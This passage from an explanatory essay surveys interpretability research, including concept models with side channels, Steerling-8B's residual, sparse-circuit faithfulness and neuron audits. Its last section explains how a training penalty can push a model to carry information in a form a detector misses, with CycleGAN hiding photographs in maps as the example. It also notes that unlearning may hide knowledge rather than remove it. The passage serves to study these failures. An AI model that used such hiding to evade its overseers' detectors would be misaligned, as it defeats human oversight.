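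AlphaGo's network supplies values to the search tree, much as a credit bureau's score supplied a value to the loan rules. A tester could estimate how much of the program's skill depends on the network by replacing it with a readable scoring rule, such as one that counts territory, and seeing how many more games the program loses.

### Concept models with a path around the concepts

Some designers add an unreadable path to make up for an incomplete list of concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. One puts unlabelled slots beside the concept scores. Another trains a second predictor on the image network's internal representation and adds its output to the concept-based prediction. Researchers call such additions residual paths, bypasses or side channels. Espinosa Zarlenga counts them as a direct route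 for leakage.

A model can have a readable final step without being readable as a whole. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a linear layer that receives several concepts and one extra neuron that already contains the answer. The layer can copy that neuron and ignore every concept, much as the exclusive-or rule passed on an answer the network had already computed.

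In one existing design, the model learns a set of logical rules about the concepts, and the side channel, a neural network, picks which rule to apply to each input. Suppose a hospital's model has two rules, one that raises the alarm if a patient's temperature is above 38°C and one that raises it if the heart rate is above 90. For a patient with a temperature of 39°C and a heart rate of 80, the network's choice of rule decides whether the alarm goes off. The doctor sees a short, correct rule but not why the network picked it over the other one.

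Debot and Marra measure dependence on a side channel by running the model in two modes. The first is the normal one. In the second, they replace the side channel's value for the particular input with the values it typically takes across the training data, so that only the concepts can respond to the input. The *sidechannel independence score* is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same answer. With two equally common answers, unrelated predictions would already agree half the time, so a score of 60% would be poor. On 1,000 test inputs, the statistical bound they use puts the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. (The paper's own example gives a margin of two points, which is too narrow.)

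Leading models of this kind relied heavily on their side channels when trained only for accuracy. Penalizing the difference between the two modes during training substantially reduced this reliance and made corrections to the concepts more effective.

Earlier methods tried to make models use their concepts as much as possible, which is a weaker requirement. Suppose a model raises an alarm only if a concept and a side channel both indicate danger. Switching the concept off cancels every alarm, so the model clearly uses the concept, but the side channel can also cancel every alarm.

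A side channel can also matter when the concepts contain all the information the task needs. Take two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and let the answer be yes if exactly one is present. A linear layer can't compute this from the concepts alone. If the side channel supplies a number $z$ that is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, the layer can compute

$$c_1 + c_2 - 2z,$$

which is always right. Removing $z$ ruins the model, although $z$ contains no information that the concepts lack. The side channel has supplied a missing calculation, and the designer could replace it with a readable rule. So when performance drops after a path is cut, the designer should check whether the readable part lacked information or was only too simple to use it.

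### Corrections that reach only one path

Correcting a concept normally leaves the side channel unchanged, so the old evidence in it may still determine the answer, as with the apple in the dark photograph.

Marcou and colleagues tried to make the correction reach both paths. Their model learns how the concepts and the unlabelled variables tend to vary together, and uses this to update the unlabelled variables when someone corrects a concept. With one concept and one unlabelled variable, the expected change is

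$$\text{change in unlabelled variable} = \frac{\text{covariance}}{\text{variance of concept}} \times \text{change in concept}.$$

If the concept's raw score has a variance of 4 and its covariance with the unlabelled variable's raw score is 2, correcting the concept's score from −1 to 3 raises the unlabelled variable's expected score by 2. If the two are independent, the covariance is 0 and the correction doesn't change that expected score.

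The design was more accurate than the competing concept models when given 22 of the usual 112 bird attributes and 9 of the usual 85 animal attributes, and corrections still worked. However, the unlabelled variables remain unreadable. The update also relies on typical relationships, so it could move those variables the wrong way for a bird that is unusual for its species.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a different remedy, *adversarial training*, which tries to remove information about the concepts from the side channel. One network learns to predict the concepts from the side channel, while the main model learns to make those predictions fail. If this works, the side channel won't hold an old value of a concept that could counteract a correction. But the predicting network may fail because it is too weak to find the information, and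 the side channel can still carry anything that the concepts don't cover.

### Language models with a remainder

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has applied the same idea to models with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary language model predicts each token from a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers produced by the earlier layers. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a module that uses this hidden state to score concepts. The module multiplies each concept's score by a list of numbers learned for that concept, then passes the sum of the results to the output layer. Anyone can then divide the score of a possible next token into one amount per concept.

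As described, the model has no direct path from the hidden state to the output. But its module includes both known concepts, such as "legal" or "apology", which are labeled in the training data, and unknown concepts, which the model forms itself. One part of the training objective trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever remains of the hidden state after subtracting the known ones, so they were meant to absorb what the labeled concepts missed. Another part discourages the two groups from duplicating each other. Across three sizes and two types of language model, the versions with and without the module performed almost equally well.

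Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, also has an openly unconstrained part. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model divides its hidden state into about 33,000 known concepts, about 100,000 discovered concepts and an unconstrained residual. On text not used in training, more than 84% of the contribution to token scores came from the concepts.

That figure covers both groups of concepts, so it isn't the share carried by concepts that people defined in advance. Guide Labs named the discovered concepts afterwards, by looking at the tokens each one promotes most strongly (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). Some are easy to recognise, such as British spelling. The discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, and the known ones between 0.35 and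 0.45. A language model given the names and top tokens rated the two groups about equally crisp. But a list of promoted tokens describes only a concept's strongest effects on the output, and doesn't show what in the text activates it.

A small contribution from the residual can also decide the answer. Suppose the concepts contribute 8.5 to the score for "cat" and 8.4 to the score for "dog", while the residual contributes 1.0 to "cat" and 1.6 to "dog". The model outputs "dog", which scores 10.0 against 9.5 for "cat". The concepts account for 84% of the winning score, but without the residual the model would have output "cat".

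Guide Labs therefore also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is better evidence than the 84%, because it shows the concepts can support most of the model's performance on those tasks. But many benchmarks only require choosing among a few answers, and a model can become noticeably worse at predicting text while still making most of the same choices.

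Training a model without the residual from the start gave a much worse result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a later report from Guide Labs, compares models trained with and without it. The model without the residual had a higher loss from the first tokens and never caught up. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible of four endings to a passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary version. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Guide Labs kept the residual, partly because it didn't know how the gap would grow in larger models.

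Both results can be right, because a residual might help a model learn but matter little after training. The experiments also differ in scale and in what they measure. Removing the residual after training tests whether the finished model depends on it, while training without it tests whether the constrained form can reach the same capability.

In the design that the report describes, the residual is what is left after subtracting the concept contributions from the hidden state, so the contributions and the residual always add up to the original hidden state. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 10, and the known and discovered concepts contribute 6 and 3, so the residual is 1. If the concept scores were wrong and the contributions were 2 and −1 instead, the residual would be 9, and the output layer would still receive 10. The structure makes the prediction depend on the concepts only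 when someone edits them while holding the residual fixed. Training has to make the concepts account for most of the hidden state.

This is a reason to worry, as simulus did in *simulus shortform* after the release, that the model could look interpretable without its concepts causing its decisions. Removing the residual has only a small effect, which is the best evidence against that worry so far, at least on the benchmarks tested.

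### Testing every path

Any model with a readable part allows a similar test. The tester lists every path information can take from input to output, removes the unreadable ones, and measures how much performance falls. The list should include values computed by other models and steps that look like technical details, such as SoLU's normalisation, which can restore weak signals.

The tester has to choose a value to replace the output of a removed path. Zero can exaggerate the damage. If a network always adds between 4 and 6 to a patient's risk score, replacing its output with zero makes every patient look too healthy, including those for whom the network had nothing useful to add. The average, 5, is better. But if another network always outputs either −5 or 5, its average of 0 may be a value that the rest of the model has never received. Using the network's output for another patient, chosen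 at random, avoids this problem, and repeating the test with several such patients gives a more stable result.

Removing paths one at a time can miss work that two of them share. Suppose a hospital's sepsis system combines a causal graph with two neural networks, one that reads the doctors' notes and one that reads the list of tests they ordered. The hospital adjusts every version to give the same number of false alarms, and counts how many of 100 sepsis cases each one finds:

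| Parts in use | Cases found |
|---|---|
| Graph and both networks | 90 |
| Graph and notes network | 89 |
| Graph and test-order network | 88 |
| Graph alone | 70 |
| Both networks without the graph | 88 |

The system finds 20 fewer cases when both networks are removed, but only one or two fewer when either is removed alone. A doctor who is worried about a patient tends to write a note and order tests, so each network can make up for the loss of the other. Removing only one network might therefore suggest that the graph finds nearly all the cases by itself. The last row shows that the networks without the graph find almost as many cases as the whole system. A tester who had removed only the graph might have concluded that it was nearly useless, although it can find 70 cases by itself.

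The number of combinations to test doubles with each added path, so ten paths that can each be on or off require 1,024 tests. It is more practical to remove all the unreadable paths at once, which shows what the readable part can do alone, and then restore them one at a time. Running the unreadable paths without the readable part shows how much the two duplicate each other.

Duplication can mislead even when the readable part does well alone. If the graph had found 90 cases without either network, the hospital would know that the graph was sufficient, but the networks could still have affected the full system's predictions. A doctor who corrected an error in the graph might find that the networks still kept the alarm from sounding. The hospital can avoid this by deleting the networks. A seller who reports that removing a path doesn't reduce performance should be willing to ship the model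 without it.

If the seller retrains the model after deleting the path, someone needs to repeat the checks on the remaining parts. Retraining may recover the lost performance by putting the missing information into the concept scores, where a path-removal test wouldn't find it.

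## Testing circuits in sparsely connected networks

A tester can also remove paths at a finer scale, by switching off single neurons and connections. This is hard in an ordinary language model, which has too many paths because each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained their weight-sparse transformers to have few connections. They then looked for the *circuit* behind each of several behaviours, a small set of components and connections that carries out the behaviour.

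### From a sparse model to a circuit

The researchers trained the models, which had the general design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on Python code. Training began with every connection in place, and the researchers gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights until, in the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 remained. They limited activations less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

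For each token, a transformer keeps a shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds its results to. Each position in the list is a *channel*. A *node* of a circuit is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads or writes one shared channel. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small coding tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the code that follows depends on the type.

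For each task, an algorithm learned an on/off switch for every node, leaving as few nodes on as possible with a target task loss of 0.15. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Nodes that were off stayed frozen at their average activation over the training text.

### Quotation marks and brackets

Gao and colleagues describe a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes quotation marks. The circuit uses an attention layer, which produces a *query*, a *key* and a *value* for each token. The layer's output at the current token is an average of the values at that token and earlier ones, with more weight on tokens whose keys match the current token's query.

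1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, the "any mark" signal serves as the key and the "which mark" signal as the value. The last token always has the same positive query, so the layer attends to the opening mark and copies its type forward. The model then outputs the matching mark.

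The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues thought a person might have found the circuit without being given the task, because there were so few edges to check. Some of its nodes had the same meaning across all the training text, but others didn't.

The bracket counter determines whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets. The layer averages this signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth. A later attention layer applies a threshold to the depth and triggers two closing brackets if the depth exceeds it.

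Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector gives 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list, with two opening brackets, has 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.1, and the model will probably close it with one bracket instead of two. If a comment before a flat list contains an unmatched opening bracket, the model will probably make the opposite mistake and close the list with two.

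The researchers tried both kinds of input and got both mistakes. The unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and its errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. Ordinary dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, which might only mean that long lists are hard for small models. The link between the errors and the depth channel is therefore better evidence for the circuit than the failures alone. It is also better evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit predicted errors on inputs that weren't used to find it.

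The bracket counter is more complicated than this description suggests. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task. In their partial explanation of the set-or-string task, one attention layer copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later one uses the name to look up the type.

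### Smaller circuits at a high price

To test whether sparse training makes circuits smaller, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that predicted code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

For a model of fixed total size, removing more connections made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more possible positions for each connection, and the choice of positions can itself store information. A million 16-bit weights hold 16 million bits. Recording their positions takes about 4.7 million bits if there are ten million possible positions and about 11.4 million if there are a billion, although a person has the same number of connections to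 read in both cases.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, and the researchers think such networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A developer who imposes this constraint therefore has to accept a less capable model or use more computation.

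Parts of the networks remained hard to read despite the limit on connections. In the more complex circuits, a concept was often spread over several nodes that also did other jobs, though much less than in dense models. Some nodes carried information in how strongly they were active, as the depth channel does, so a label such as "nested list" describes only part of what they pass on. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day's work for each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

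Because sparse models can't replace the most capable dense ones, the team also tried using them to interpret existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside *bridges*, which convert its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and transferred the change through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar edit for colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the dense model still produces the outputs, so anything the sparse model and bridges miss stays hidden.

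### A circuit for a nonsense task

Freezing everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit can do the task, and deleting the circuit shows that the model's performance depends on those nodes. But the nodes may do something different in the full model from what they do in the pruned one. Neither test would reveal this, so neither can establish that the circuit is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the model actually performs.

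In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and reproduced much of the original result. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable.

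Drori then made a nonsense version of one of the tasks. In the real task, the model reads a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach" and must continue with "he" or "she" to match the name. In the nonsense version, it must continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No story would have taught the model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time. This circuit had about 30 nodes, while the real task needed about 10.

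The pruning algorithm can do this because a model with 10,000 nodes contains more than $10^{87}$ different groups of 30, and for almost any task, some of those groups will perform it. Earlier researchers had similarly found groups of connections that performed well on image tasks in networks with random weights. One commenter objected that searching through enough scrap metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but this doesn't prove that looking at a screw tells you nothing about its purpose. The nonsense task required three times as many nodes, so circuit size is still somewhat informative. But a 30-node circuit is small, and someone who saw only the circuit could have mistaken it for something the model had learned.

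Drori also compared the same nodes before and after pruning. In one pruned circuit, a node detected whether the first person named in a sentence was female and adjusted the pronoun accordingly. In the full model, that node's activation at the last token didn't depend on the first name. Another node separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the circuit for "he" and "she", the original attention layer attended mainly to the name, while the pruned one attended equally to every token. The pruned circuit still worked because the values it averaged were close to zero everywhere except at names.

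These differences affect predictions. Drori's pronoun task with two names uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the right pronoun matches the gender of the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs chose the opposite gender to the second name, and got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong. Like the simplified bracket models of Friedman and colleagues, they matched the full model on familiar inputs but followed a different rule.

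### How pruning can cheat

Part of the problem is layer normalisation, which also restored weak signals in the softmax linear units. Suppose the nodes of a full model together contribute 10 units towards the right answer, in an activation vector of magnitude 100. Normalisation divides by the magnitude, leaving 0.1. A pruned circuit might contribute only 1 unit, but if pruning has cut the magnitude to 2, normalisation leaves 0.5. The few nodes in the circuit then appear to produce an effect that took many nodes in the full model.

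When Drori held the normalisation at the scale it had in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. Holding the scale fixed improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model but reduced it in another, so it isn't a complete remedy.

The choice of replacement value may matter too. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. Drori later thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The criticism is therefore harder to apply directly to the coding circuits, which used averages and came from different models. The bracket counter also predicted errors in the full model, which an unfaithful circuit would be unlikely to do.

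Drori's conclusion is about the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. A sparse model may contain a small, readable circuit even if pruning returns a different one. It is still unclear how much of the 16-fold advantage would remain if the pruning method required circuits to be faithful, and Drori proposed running that comparison.

Testing a circuit requires a way to measure its faithfulness, and Drori's attempt was unsatisfactory. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was removed, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep activations in their normal range. Gao and colleagues had also warned that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test, and pointed to a stricter one called *causal scrubbing*, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent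 under the explanation. For instance, if only the type of quotation mark matters, activations from one double-quoted string should work equally well for another.

A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which nodes to remove. The commenter's group had met the same problem when breaking models' weights into simpler components. In this test, the pruning algorithm picks the nodes to keep, and an opposing algorithm then chooses which of the others to remove to maximize the loss. If those other nodes are irrelevant, removing any subset of them should not change the loss much.

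Suppose that a score above zero produces "he", the one kept node contributes +1, and two discarded nodes contribute +4 and −4. The score is 1 whether both discarded nodes are running or both are removed, so the circuit seems to match the model perfectly. But when the adversary removes only the +4 node, the score falls to −3 and the answer changes to "she". The test reveals two important nodes that the ordinary method missed because their contributions cancelled out.

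An unrestricted adversary could break even faithful circuits by exploiting random noise in particular inputs. The commenter's group therefore requires the adversary to use one set of removals for a whole batch of examples. The commenter expected this to remove the need to hold the normalisation fixed, but gave no results for weight-sparse models.

### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) also avoids the problems of pruning, by switching off one weight at a time in an otherwise intact model. It tests whether a short description can predict where that weight matters.

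The researchers ran each model with and without the weight and collected the places where its predictions changed most. From these, a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions. One function returned "true" at the words "import" and "from". To test a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the function returned "true", and then removed it only where the function returned "true".

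Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only at the tokens its description covers, "import" and "from", reduces the increase to 0.0001, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only at the other tokens leaves an increase of 0.0009, which recovers 10%. The score is the lower of the first share and one minus the second, both 0.9 here. A description had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens, which ruled out descriptions that were true nearly everywhere.

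Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied this to sampled nonzero weights from the feedforward layers of two sparse models and two dense ones. One of the dense models is Pythia-70m, a small language model that researchers often use for experiments. The last column counts only weights whose descriptions scored reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
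|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. In that pair, sparse training raised the reliable share about sixfold. The four models kept the same order when the researchers used other language models to write the descriptions, although the percentages changed by up to about 30 points.

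Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Counting the zeros as interpretable would hide this. If 99% of a model's weights are zero, and therefore do nothing, and 15% of the rest have descriptions, a seller could report that 99.15% of the weights are interpretable.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider their figures a lower bound because the functions used only the text around a token. The functions couldn't express whether a phrase refers to a person, and none tracked state such as whether a string is still open, as the quotation-mark circuit does. A description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

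The method found distinctions that neuron descriptions leave out. One neuron in the coding model was active mostly on numbers, so "detects digits" would be a reasonable label. It had nine nonzero input weights, and the weight descriptions distinguished several of them by whether the number had one, two or three digits.

### Shortcuts that look like explanations

Researchers studying ordinary dense models often use a *transcoder*, a second network trained to imitate a feedforward layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Researchers then trace circuits through these features instead of the original neurons.

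This explanation is post hoc but also constrained, because a penalty on active features shapes the second network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that the penalty can favour the wrong explanation. In a toy model whose real computation was known, cross-layer transcoders could match the outputs while misrepresenting a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

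A model that names the capital of a given city's state might go from Dallas to Texas in one layer and from Texas to Austin in a later one. A faithful account needs an active feature for each step. But a single cross-layer feature that responds to Dallas could supply both "Texas" and "Austin" directly, and would incur a smaller penalty because only one feature is active. A reader would then conclude that the model had memorised the answer for Dallas, and would expect an edit to "Texas" to leave that answer unchanged.

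In preliminary evidence from real language models, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. A tester can settle such a disagreement by changing the supposed intermediate step inside the original model. On this task, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that represented steps such as going from a city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the model's answer, so the model appears to use this chain of steps, at least for these questions.

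### How tangled ordinary networks are

The case for sparse training began from the premise that dense networks are tangled. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that most neurons in dense networks seem to perform many distinct functions, but a year later that looked much less certain.

Arora and colleagues tested whether a dense model's own neurons could form small circuits. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". Their measure was the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, and they defined

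$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{gap with only the circuit running} - \text{gap with all nodes frozen}}{\text{gap in the full model} - \text{gap with all nodes frozen}}.$$

Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with every node frozen at its average, and 3.6 with only the circuit running. Faithfulness is then (3.6 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.9. A companion measure replaces the 3.6 with the gap when only the circuit is frozen, and it should be close to zero.

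About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than extracted features, partly because they examined a layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Examining neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap between neurons and features. But these measures are averages from freezing tests, so they share some of the weaknesses that Drori found. A circuit of 200 neurons could also have up to 19,900 interacting pairs, compared with nine edges in the quotation-mark circuit.

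In Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. On this account, many apparent mixtures grow from a single idea during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The change since 2023 is harder to measure. That year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but *I Can See Everything* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% involves different models and different standards. Hindustan Times reports a new estimate of about 70% for GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project, from a random sample of 500 neurons. Nanda thought Cammarata defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and didn't think the work significantly changed the big picture.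 Cammarata agrees that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes.

Testing whether a description predicts a neuron's activity avoids some of this argument. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of neurons and had it predict whether each neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, though the comparison passages were random text, which is usually easy to rule out. In a harder test, the model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. They still found some neurons that responded to a mix of unrelated things.

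A neuron's effect can be simpler than the list of inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a version of Llama that is active in questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. An automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't include the name. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Knowledge of a fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpreted one neuron at a time.

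Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for examining "unlearning", which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a lower test score after unlearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

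Even when neurons are readable, the connections between them still need explaining. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), from researchers at Anthropic, examined this in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They described the model through tokens, positions and extracted features, and calculated a separate weight for every direct connection between them. This produced about 331 million weights, because connections that had shared the same few channels now each had their own weight.

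Many of those weights were misleading. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token was to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. This connection was *interference*, a side effect of passing many connections through a small number of channels. Competing signals usually outweighed it, so it had little effect on the output, but anyone reading the weights from largest to smallest would have seen it first.

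Deleting the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1. Even the smaller version has about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would need fewer weights. So far, making the parts readable has moved much of the difficulty into the connections.

Sparse training is still useful when neurons are already readable, because it limits the connections between them. The dense models did worst in the test of single weights, where no more than 1.5% of their weights had a reliable description. A developer who only needs to know what a neuron responds to or promotes may be able to study an ordinary model and avoid the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation. One who needs to trace every step from input to output has a better chance with a sparse model,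 at least for tasks as small as closing a quotation mark.

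## How training pressure affects what stays visible

A stronger learner tries more arrangements of its weights, so it seems more likely to find one with unreadable content somewhere the constraint doesn't reach. The commenter who objected to Drexler's graphs expected this. How far it is true depends on whether the constraint is a structural limit or a training penalty.

### Limits and penalties under a stronger learner

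A structural limit holds however strong the learner is. If only three yes-or-no values pass from one part of a model to the next, the later part can distinguish at most eight cases. A stronger learner might make fuller use of the eight combinations, including using some for information that the labels don't describe. The hidden content can therefore grow with the learner's strength, but only up to a maximum that the designer can calculate in advance. This limit applies only to what passes between the two parts and doesn't restrict the computation inside either one.

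A penalty has no such ceiling, because training lowers

$$\text{task error} + \lambda \times \text{amount detected},$$

and the amount detected can differ from the amount present. Suppose a lender doesn't want its model to use applicants' postcodes, and penalises the model whenever a detector finds a postcode in its activations. With $\lambda = 0.05$, three possible models might compare as follows:

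| Model | Task error | Detector reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the postcode openly | 0.08 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Doesn't use the postcode | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Uses it in a form the detector misses | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

A learner that can reach all three will end up with the third. A weaker one may stop at the second, because training moves in small steps and may never reach the third. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, since it changes only the total for open use.

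But a stronger learner may also find better readable models. If it can reach an error of 0.08 from income and repayment history alone, and using the postcode doesn't lower that error, training doesn't favor a model that hides its use of the postcode. The Rashomon argument suggests that this will often happen on noisy tabular data. Training favors hiding only when information or computation left out of the readable form would improve performance on the task.

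### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of picture into another, shows what can happen when the task does reward this. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. One network, $F$, turned photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turned maps into photographs.

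The photographs and maps didn't come in matching pairs, so the training loss couldn't compare $F$'s map with the correct one. It used two other scores. Separate networks learned to tell generated pictures from real ones, and $F$ and $G$ scored better when their pictures passed as real. The second score, the *cycle-consistency loss*, came from converting each photograph $x$ and each map $y$ into the other form and back, then measuring how far the result was from the original:

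$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|.$$

A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Photographs with different roof colours or tree positions can all correspond to the same map, so nobody could recover the right photograph from an ordinary map. This undermined the hope that $F$ would have to put the photograph's content into the map's visible features for $G$ to recover it.

$G$ recovered it anyway, almost exactly. In one case it perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey on the map. Chu and colleagues raised the contrast of the generated maps and found fine variation in areas that had looked blank. They then added random noise to the maps, and even noise too faint to see, about 3 brightness levels out of 256, changed the recovered photographs nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving a map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine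 detail, destroyed the recovery. Smoothly varying noise made little difference, although it altered the part of the map that people look at. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained pattern rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

They also edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ drew both trees.

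A map has plenty of room for this. A 256-by-256-pixel map with three colour values per pixel has 196,608 values. Moving each value up or down by one level could store one bit, or about 25 kilobytes in total, enough for a small compressed photograph.

This can happen without any intention to hide information. Early in training, $F$'s maps presumably contain slight accidental variations, some of which depend on the photograph. If $G$ responds to one of them in a useful way, the recovered photograph gets a little closer to the original. Training then strengthens both the variation and the response, over many thousands of repetitions. The networks that scored realism didn't prevent this, because the maps still looked like maps. The designers wanted a meaningful translation, but the loss measured only realism and recovery, and the hidden pattern let the networks do well on both.

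Chu and colleagues also found that the change needed to make $G$ produce a chosen photograph became fainter as training went on. So more optimisation within a single run made $G$ more sensitive to hidden patterns.

Compressing every map before passing it to $G$ would have blocked this particular pattern, but the loss would still have rewarded any other way of carrying the information. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels to hold the extra information. The contents of that channel might still be unreadable, but a user would at least know that $G$ needed more than the visible map.

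### Gwern's warning

In response to the softmax linear units, Gwern applied the CycleGAN result to interpretability. He worried that every interpretability method might reward covert algorithms, in which a network looks simple but hides its real computation. The softmax linear units fit this description only partly. They probably hid some features from the raters, but their training did not include a score for looking interpretable.

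Gwern also argues that research incentives can leave complexity undetected, even if nobody trains a model against a detector. Papers and funding go to methods that produce readable-looking models with almost no loss in performance, and a method can meet that standard by being too weak to detect what is still unreadable. Gwern's example was saliency maps, whose attractive pictures convinced researchers but which later turned out to work less well than they had thought.

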